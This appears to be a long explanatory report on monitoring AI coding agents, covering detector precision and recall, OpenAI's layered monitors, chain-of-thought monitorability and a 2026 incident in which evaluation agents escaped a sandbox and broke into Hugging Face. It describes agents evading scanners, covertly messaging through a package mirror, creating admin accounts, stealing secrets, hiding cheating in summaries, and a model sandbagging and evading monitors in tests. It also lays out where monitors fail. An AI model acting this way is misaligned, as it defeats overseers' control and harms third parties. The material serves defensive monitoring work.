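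The judge is a stronger model with more context, such as the user's role and what the user may authorize. Here, the screen might flag the second part because creating a token resembles an attempt to keep access. The judge would check for a request or permission that explains the token, find none, and report the token's creation.

Finally, each finding cites the identifiers of the original events, because models misread transcripts, as METR found when it used agents to search the Hugging Face transcripts. A reviewer who receives "created an unrequested credential, e-58" can look up that tool call and, from there, the process and the registry's own record.

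Snowflake's detector also records a failure, rather than a harmless session, when a model returns an error or a malformed answer. It keeps the data, prompts and settings of each evaluation fixed so that someone can trace a result back to what produced it. Reviewers must give a reason for every decision and can't erase earlier decisions.

A language model can review a transcript's content only if it was recorded, and logging systems may not collect it. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* describes a set-up in which a gateway records every request to the model, and the harness can add records of tool calls to the same table. The harness records are off by default, and capturing the full text is a separate option. If a company says it "monitors agent traces", it helps to ask whether both are on.

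### What Snowflake found

Snowflake ran its October detector on a fixed set of internal data. Reviewers then examined the flagged sessions in depth, including the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorization and the outcomes. Of 610 flagged sessions, they confirmed 21 detections, labeled 2 as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context and found that 561 were authorized engineering or security work.

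Precision was therefore 21/610, or about 3.4 percent, and reviewers read 29 sessions for every confirmed case. Even if all 28 unsettled sessions were genuine, precision would rise only to 8 percent. The harmless sessions included security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and code optimization, all of which can involve the same commands as an attack. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique nor the model's stated confidence was a good substitute for context. The confirmed cases included misuse by users and actions by agents that went beyond the apparent request. Some were attempts that other controls had blocked.

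It is tempting to read the 21 cases as a measure of how much misbehaviour there was. They can't be, because the detector chose which sessions people reviewed. The share of bad sessions that a monitor catches is

recall = TP/(TP + FN),

where TP is the number it caught and FN the number it missed. The review supplies TP. Nobody reviewed the unflagged sessions, so FN could be 2 or 2,000 and the published figures would be the same. Snowflake itself warns against treating the results as production accuracy. It also designed this detector for cyber misuse by users, not for agents that go astray in general, so the agents' own overreach may be particularly undercounted.

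In a later post, Snowflake described a new version, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, which covers both agent overreach and misuse by users. A light model screens the transcripts, and a reasoning model judges the flagged ones using information about roles and authorization.

| Data | What the detector flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data used in October | 610 sessions | 21 confirmed, 2 candidates, 26 needing context, 561 authorized |
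| About 6,000 sessions by authorized attack testers | Risky activity for every tester at first; no alerts once it considered their permissions | No alerts to review |
| About 12,000 agent runs by engineering staff | 3 people | 1 confirmed rogue agent; 2 cases of ordinary development |
| Daily use, about 18,000 runs a day | Under 0.2 percent of runs | Not reported |

The attack testers' sessions are useful for measuring false alarms because their legitimate work closely resembles real attacks. Snowflake doesn't mention any deliberate overstepping in these sessions, so they are a poor test of missed cases, and a detector that excused everything the testers did would have scored just as well. In the confirmed case among the engineers, an agent terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people had been developing software in a way that resembled network scanning.

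To look for cases its detector had missed, Snowflake had three reasoning models independently read every trace, including those the detector had passed, and a person reviewed the traces the models disagreed on. This is clearly better than reviewing only flagged sessions, but Snowflake's post doesn't report how many disagreements there were or how many missed cases they revealed. If all three models made the same mistake on a trace, no person would have reviewed it.

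A flag rate under 0.2 percent means fewer than 36 flagged runs a day, which a small team could read. The detector could have reached that rate by becoming more precise or by becoming less sensitive. Snowflake's October post also reports 98.2 percent accuracy for a fast model but doesn't describe the test data. The engineers found only one confirmed case in about 12,000 runs, and on runs like those, a monitor that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9 percent accurate. Snowflake plans to sell the detector, and it deserves credit for publishing the unflattering figure of 561.

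### From coding agents to training runs at OpenAI

OpenAI has for some time used language models to check its employees' coding agents for actions that don't match what the user wanted. Its accounts of what else it monitored before August 2026 differ slightly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the main focus as internal deployments and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's technical report a week later described the focus as internal coding "rather than research workloads". By either account, many training runs and evaluations with tools had no such monitoring.

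The July post about long-running models explains why OpenAI began to review whole sequences of actions. In one session, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an access token, and the model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognized it. Checking each command separately would have found little wrong with the later ones. A monitor reading the full session had ample evidence, because the model had said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

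After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay.

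Some of the misses were not obviously minor. In one, the model looked for a missing resource by logging in to its user's other machines, and tried but failed to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill, which failed only because the machine was already hanging. The failed logins are unusual account activity that a sandbox operator would want to know about, and an ordinary rule on refused logins could have caught them.

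OpenAI published this post on July 20 and reported no serious circumvention in its internal deployment since restoring access several weeks earlier. Agents in OpenAI's evaluations had broken into Hugging Face the week before the post. The monitor may have worked well in the internal deployment, but it evidently wasn't running in those evaluations.

In August, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion, use tools in training or evaluations. For its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is much more than the few percent that a kernel recorder adds to running time, though the two figures measure different things.

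OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out the current system in layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, look for suspicious patterns |
| 1 | A reviewer model reads recent messages, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent reads the available transcripts, reconstructs events and can run code to examine evidence |
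| 3 | An automated investigation follows, before people respond |

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses the probes only as a first screen and also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity the probes don't flag. Such sampling would fill the gap in Snowflake's October review, because it allows an estimate of how many cases are missed. If the later layers found 2 real cases in a sample of 500 from 10,000 unflagged items, the best estimate for all 10,000 would be 40. That estimate would still leave out any cases the later layers can't recognize.

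Advanced training runs and employees' coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, which reads them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to save space. An agent might alter a file in the first minute of a turn and finish the turn hours later. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes for this or a similar reason. Checking at each summary also makes sense, since a summary can leave things out. According to OpenAI's technical report, some models in the Hugging Face incident tried to misuse the summaries to hide evidence of cheating.

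### The claim that the new monitor would have caught the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report states that the monitoring system the company had in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today reported that a later replay of the recorded activity produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

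OpenAI is making this claim about its own system, which it tested on an incident it had already studied closely. It acknowledges that it used hindsight to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system had the same improvements, the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar incident. The 30 minutes also start at the sandbox escape, nearly two months after agents posted their first note on the package mirror on May 12. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run.

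Even so, the claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about attacking other companies and a competent monitor should flag such reasoning. The September case described earlier, in which a monitor flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, is better evidence because OpenAI didn't know beforehand what the monitor should find. OpenAI's October account also includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitor, and audits of current traffic. Those should be more informative about future incidents than any number of replays.

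### Reasoning has to be readable and faithful

Much of this success depends on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The text is useful only if people or other models can understand it and if it reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. Researchers call this combination monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organizations, warned early on that it may be fragile.

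Training can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises companies in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing the reasoning. Developers can try to track the problem with tests like those that Guan, Wang and colleagues propose in *Monitoring Monitorability* for comparing models and training methods.

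Models' reasoning became harder to monitor in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this weakness as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide things in it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the overall change "a substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

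These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly ordinary reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if a monitor finds misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning, and the newer model reveals less there, the number of flags could fall even if behaviour stayed the same. The overview gives no estimate of how much of the drop this might explain.

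Agents' written reasoning will probably become harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Stronger basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts worry about Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its computation before it writes anything. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer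 follow a model's reasoning at all.

An operator has a strong reason to stop a run if the agent's reasoning states a plan to bypass a control. A clean transcript is not a strong reason to trust the run, because coding agents already leave things out. Two of the models in Ghosh's study never mentioned their cheating unless he asked.

### Checking the transcript against system events

Some weaknesses of transcripts disappear when an operator compares them with the records of the operating system and outside services. Here are four comparisons from versions of the constructed example:

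| Transcript | Other records | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests after my last edit" | No test process started after that edit | The statement is false |
| The harness shows one command | The kernel shows an unrelated program | Someone altered the call, or the harness changed it |
| No mention of a new token | A script contacted the registry, which logged `token.create` | The transcript is incomplete |
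| "The expected value was out of date" | One write to the test file | The records agree, but the reason may still be false |

Comparing the records can expose faked tool calls like those METR found, but it can't establish why the agent acted. In the last row, both records are accurate, but the operator still doesn't know whether the agent believed what it wrote. The comparison also doesn't help if an agent has altered both records, or if the act took place at an outside service that keeps no log.

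Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect. An agent that could fix the parser but chose not to would read files, run tests and report that it had found no solution. Like those of an agent that had honestly tried, its commands would match its transcript exactly.

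## False alarms, missed events and limits common to all methods

Snowflake's reviewers read 29 flagged sessions for every confirmed case. A much more accurate monitor could have a similar problem because nearly all agent runs are harmless, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs and 10 of them are bad. A monitor flags 99 percent of the bad runs and 1 percent of the harmless ones. On average it flags 9.9 bad runs and 999.9 harmless ones, so its precision is 9.9/1,009.8, or about 1 percent. The general formula is

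precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate (the share of runs that are bad), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Reducing f has a large effect:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Improving detection would hardly raise precision. If the monitor caught all 10 bad runs, precision in the first row would still be about 1 percent.

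People who hear that a test is 99 percent accurate tend to overlook how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even with perfect detection and only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of the alarms would be false. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than its ability to recognize intrusions does. He also assumed, generously in his view, that a security officer would tolerate alarms that are wrong half the time. He based this assumption on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

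*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of these, or 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

One assumption in the example with 100,000 runs is the base rate, which is invented and strongly affects precision. If 7 percent of runs were bad, about the share of METR's transcripts that contained faked tool calls, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.88. Published precision can therefore mislead if bad runs are more common in the test data than in real use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87 percent of the test runs were failures, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. The paper calculates that one of its detectors, set to flag 10 percent of good runs, would have a precision of 0.25 if 5 percent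 of runs failed and 0.06 if 1 percent did.

The example also assumes that the monitor makes one decision per run. Many monitors check each tool call, and each check can raise a false alarm. The classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If a harmless run has 100 such calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33 percent.

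Errors tend to cluster in the same runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an activation probe that detects signs that a model is about to leak data. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per call, about 69 percent of episodes would have had a false alarm if errors were independent, but only 59 percent did. An operator who wants the rate per run has to measure it directly.

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens when an alarm is raised. A false block in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because the agent looks for another way to proceed, while an alert to a person takes several minutes of their attention. Lowering the false-positive rate also means missing more real events. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of real tool calls. A second, more careful stage cut this to 0.4 percent, but the share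 of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 such actions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

### Agents that set off rules for intruders

Rules written to catch human intruders also fire on coding agents. *When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security vendor Sophos in July 2026, covers a week of June data from customers' Windows machines. Sophos counted the machines on which its rules had blocked something a coding agent started. Rules about access to credentials accounted for 56.2 percent of this count and rules about running programs for 28.8 percent. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines. Its three largest shares would fit a total as small as 73 machines (41, 21 and 3), though larger totals also fit, so small differences between the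 shares may mean little.

The most common credential rule made up 42.6 percent of the credential group. It fires when a process uses a Windows function to decrypt saved browser credentials. Sophos gives the example of GStack, a popular collection of skills for coding agents. One of its skills lets the agent operate a browser for the user and runs a PowerShell command that decrypts browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should block it. Sophos doesn't report how many of the rule's hits came from GStack.

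An operator tired of such alerts might exclude every process that a coding agent starts. The rule would then also ignore an agent that had followed a planted instruction and was decrypting the same passwords for an outsider. The program, the user and the Windows function would be the same in both cases, so an exclusion based on them cannot distinguish harmless use from an attack.

The Hacker News (2026) summarizes a more selective approach, in which operators can narrow the rules about running programs by the agent's process, its workspace or the reputation of the site it downloads from, but should leave the credential rules in force. In one of Sophos' cases, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. When a rule blocked the download utility, Codex switched to another, as a human attacker would. An exception for that site would have stopped the alarm while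 leaving the rule active for every other destination, whereas an exception for Codex as a whole would have disabled the rule for all of its downloads.

Exclusions also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, convincingly, that this happens because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. Operators can counter this by giving every exclusion an owner and an end date, and by continuing to log the excluded events without alerting anyone.

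### Combining signals

Two monitors can do better than one if their errors differ. Suppose the operator adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first and investigates only the runs that both flag. If their false alarms are independent, both flag a harmless run 0.01 percent of the time (1 percent of 1 percent). Precision then rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent, and the pair still catches 98 percent of bad runs.

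Now suppose the second monitor also flags half of the harmless runs that the first one flags. About 500 false alarms remain, and precision is only 2 percent. This overlap is realistic because a rule and a language model can both misclassify an authorized security test as an attack.

Alerting when either monitor flags a run misses fewer events but raises more false alarms than requiring both to flag it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states that alerting on either monitor helps when the two miss different events, and that requiring both helps when they raise false alarms on different runs. Requiring more and more signals eventually lowers detection too far, for the same reason that a two-stage monitor catches less than its screen does alone.

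A large experiment with Claude Code shows that people and a classifier can miss the same dangerous commands more often than chance would predict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent) and missed 116. If the two kinds of error were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116 (13.6 percent), but they caught 6.

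A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and may be because some commands looked harmless to both the classifier and the testers. Adding human approval would have cut the classifier's miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But the share of commands the testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts.

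Using several language models as monitors has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, so replacing both monitors with better models may reduce the benefit of having two.

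Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that agents had written to the same specification, using a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Neither study tested transcript monitors, but both suggest that a second model would help somewhat, though much less than multiplying the error rates would predict.

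*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that models from different vendors can't correct a mistake in the specification they share. In monitoring, the specification describes what the task permits. If it wrongly allows agents to create tokens, five models that follow it will all approve the second token in the constructed example.

Monitors that use different records are more likely to make different mistakes. King and colleagues' results support this, since system events and transcripts revealed different attacks. Anthropic's classifier partly applies this principle by using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't affect its decisions. A second monitor can check the agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent.

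### Limits that remain with every method

| Limit | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Events outside the recorded boundary | List everything the sandbox can reach, then log it or block it | Services without audit logs, and connections nobody knew about |
| Lost events | Regular signals from each recorder, sequence numbers and comparison between logs | The operator can find the gap but not what happened in it |
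| A compromised kernel or host | Send records out immediately, keep separate network and control-plane logs, and rebuild the host from a clean image | Later acts that never left the host |
| Activity spread over separate runs | Search across runs by shared file, account or destination | Links that no log contains, and more false alarms |
| Permission that nobody stated | Write down each task's limits and require a question before irreversible acts | Situations that nobody foresaw |
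| Harm before the alert | Check risky acts before they happen, and use short-lived credentials and backups | Acts that the check misses, and data that has already left |

Rules and language models can both detect only what the logs record. Better analysis of process events won't reveal how a token was used at an outside registry. After missing an incident, operators sometimes buy a better detector when they first need to collect another log.

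**Lost events** do the most damage to methods that connect several steps. *Danger Theory* (2008) describes this as a known problem for detectors that recognize an intrusion from a series of alerts, which can fail if part of the series is missing. Periodic checks inevitably miss some events, such as file changes that the agent undoes before the next check. An operator can reduce the damage by reviewing any run with an unexplained gap in its records, even if the surviving records look normal.

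**A compromised kernel** makes every recorder that depends on it unreliable, including eBPF programs and file-integrity checks running on that host. Records sent off the machine before the compromise are still useful, and the network proxy can still log outgoing traffic. But if an agent later reads or changes something on the host and sends nothing out, there may be no trustworthy record of it.

**Separate runs** can each look harmless but cause harm together. For example, one run might leave a token in a shared cache and another might use it. Many detection systems cannot detect this because they evaluate one event or one run at a time. Sigma's ordinary rules, for instance, test each log record separately. *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (2018) surveys alert correlation systems, which combine reports from different detectors to find larger patterns. For agents, this means combining reports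 across runs as well as logs. But two runs that use the same package mirror are usually just installing packages, so the operator should start with rarer links, such as a file that one run wrote and only one other run read.

Context can also get lost within a run when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if a user had written it, so unauthorized work looks authorized. Anthropic checks the instruction at delegation, while the original request is still available, and reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its results.

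**Unstated permission** caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the version history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, in which the classifier missed 81 percent of overstepping actions. That figure is compatible with Anthropic's 17 percent because the test concentrated on the hardest cases. Clearer instructions from users would help more than a better model here, since even a careful person couldn't be sure what the user meant.

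A monitor that reads only completed work cannot prevent **harm before the alert**. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. Checking actions before they run, as Claude Code's classifier does, can prevent the harm, but every false alarm then blocks legitimate work. It makes sense to keep such checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared data, creating credentials or publishing files.

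### How to measure a monitor

An operator can evaluate a monitor in four ways, each covering something the others miss: planting test events, running the monitor on known-harmless runs, reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs and measuring the detection delay.

**Planted test events** are harmless imitations of bad acts. In the constructed example, the operator could have a test run create a registry token with no permissions, then check whether the alert reaches the person on duty. The share of planted events that raise an alert estimates the detection rate for acts of that kind. A planted event can be text alone, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers, which changed only the text of the permission prompt and never ran a dangerous command.

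The people who tune the monitor should not have access to all the tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved its classifier. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the shared examples.

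Artificial attacks may be easier to detect than real misbehaviour. An earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 17 percent of real overeager actions. The two sets contained different kinds of acts, which may explain part of the difference.

The operator measures the false-positive rate by replaying **known-harmless runs**, which people have already reviewed, and counting the alerts. The set should include difficult cases, such as authorized security tests and repairs that require editing a test, because simple repairs alone would make the rate look too low.

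**A random sample of unflagged runs** is the only one of the four that can reveal unexpected kinds of misbehaviour the monitor missed. AI News reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in about five months. It raised around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The lack of highest-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that someone also checked sessions the monitor had not flagged.

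Finding no misses in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged runs is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen runs include no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same approximation was used earlier as a rule of thumb for Agent-Warden and AgentSpy.

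Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 runs chosen at random from the other 99,000. The upper bound on the share of unflagged runs that are bad is 3/300, or 1 percent, so as many as 990 bad runs could remain. If there were 10 bad runs and the monitor had missed them all, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3 percent chance of including any. Reviewers would probably find nothing wrong, just as they would if the monitor had caught all 10. They would need to read about 30,000 unflagged runs and find nothing wrong to lower the upper bound to 10 bad runs.

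Reviewers also miss incidents. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced security analysts recognize 85 to 90 percent of real incidents. At 85 percent, the bound becomes 3/(0.85 × 300), or about 1.2 percent. Operators can find more misses by also reviewing runs that handled valuable credentials or scored just below the alert threshold. They should keep these runs out of the random sample because the formula doesn't apply to runs chosen for being risky.

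To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is at most 0.01 percent, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless runs without any alerts. Few published evaluations are that large, so when one reports "no false positives", the true rate could usually still be high enough for false alerts to far outnumber true ones.

**Detection delay** is easiest to measure with planted events, because the operator knows exactly when each one happened. The clock should stop when somebody acts on the alert or an automatic response begins. An average can hide the most important cases. If five planted events lead to action after 2 minutes, 3 minutes, 5 minutes, 4 hours and never, the average of the four delays is about an hour, which isn't close to any of them and leaves out the miss. Reporting that three of five led to action within 5 minutes is more useful, because the operator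 can compare that time with how quickly the harm would occur. An attacker may use a stolen cloud key within 90 seconds, for example, so even 5 minutes would be too slow.

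## How monitoring performed in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble on a shared package server three times before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time agents kept misusing the server. The UK's AISI took about three days to notice that an agent was acting against real people during one of its tests, but then stopped the test within an hour.

Most of the evidence comes from the organizations involved. OpenAI's timeline is detailed and often unflattering, and the company brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Redwood Research and METR independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but Redwood says the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to METR (2026), OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13,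 and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later.

### OpenAI, April to July

Agents wrote their first file to OpenAI's package mirror at 07:59 UTC on April 20, according to the event table in OpenAI's technical report. The credential the agents shared for downloads also let them write files. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and agents gradually came to use the mirror as a message board.

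By May 26, agents were also using a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't report what the team did about it.

On the evening of June 26, agents gained administrator rights through another flaw. They created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37, and downloaded a plugin at 23:01. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services to connect to. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can develop working attacks on software flaws. They also found its agents using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a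 port sweep may not have seemed alarming during a hacking test.

Agents overloaded the mirror, and it failed late on July 4. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and plugins that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt mirror running by 01:16 on July 6. Incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board, although responders had identified it a week earlier. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

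The rebuilt mirror kept agents off the internet for about 47 hours. It rejected three requests for outside addresses at 12:56 on July 6, but agents got past it at 00:06 on July 8. They set up a new message board the same day, and by 04:38 on July 11 they were extracting internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert of its own from this period.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under July 16.

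At 12:03 on July 19, the security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to the mirror. This alert led to the end of the activity, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, broken out of a container onto its host and created another administrator account. The secrets included sensor credentials for the security tool itself, though OpenAI doesn't report that anyone interfered with the tool.

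Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. A package mirror needs few administrators, so an alert for every new administrator account should have produced very few false alarms. OpenAI gives creation times for only a few of these accounts, so it isn't clear how early the first alert would have come.

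Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account used by the agents. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. This led the companies to connect the two cases.

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Reuters, July 24) that OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. The timeline OpenAI published a month later supports the article's main claim.

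| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the mirror, May 12, 17:06 | Internal team sees message-board activity, around May 26 | About 14 days |
| First administrator account, June 26, 20:28 | Security incident opened, July 5, 19:50 | 8 days 23 hours |
| Internet access after the rebuild, July 8, 00:06 | Identity alert, July 19, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | Identity alert, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
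| Identity alert, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The third row is probably the fairest measure of OpenAI's detection in July, because internet access clearly breached the sandbox's limits. The time in that row was at least 1,100 times as long as the 15 minutes or less that an alert took in the September case described earlier. The September figure comes from OpenAI and covers one case, but it suggests that the company's monitoring had improved a great deal.

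### Hugging Face: detection and reconstruction

Hugging Face collects unusual events from its security records and uses a language model to separate likely threats from routine noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by correlating several of these events, none of which was conclusive on its own.

A longer technical timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27 is less favorable than the earlier account. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several security systems produced signals during the intrusion, but Hugging Face did not connect them in time or give the alerts a high enough priority. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late.

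The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first useful alert, so we can only set an upper limit on the delay. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. That was almost 58 hours after they first obtained internal data.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay, contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. They were unevenly distributed:

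| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, persistence and clean-up |

On July 11, the agents averaged more than five actions a minute over 24 hours. No analyst could have followed that many actions by hand, and most achieved nothing, as Fortune (2026) noted.

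Hugging Face couldn't have seen all of these actions as they happened. About 28 percent took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents obtained any internal data. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, explains that Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence partly from agent logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

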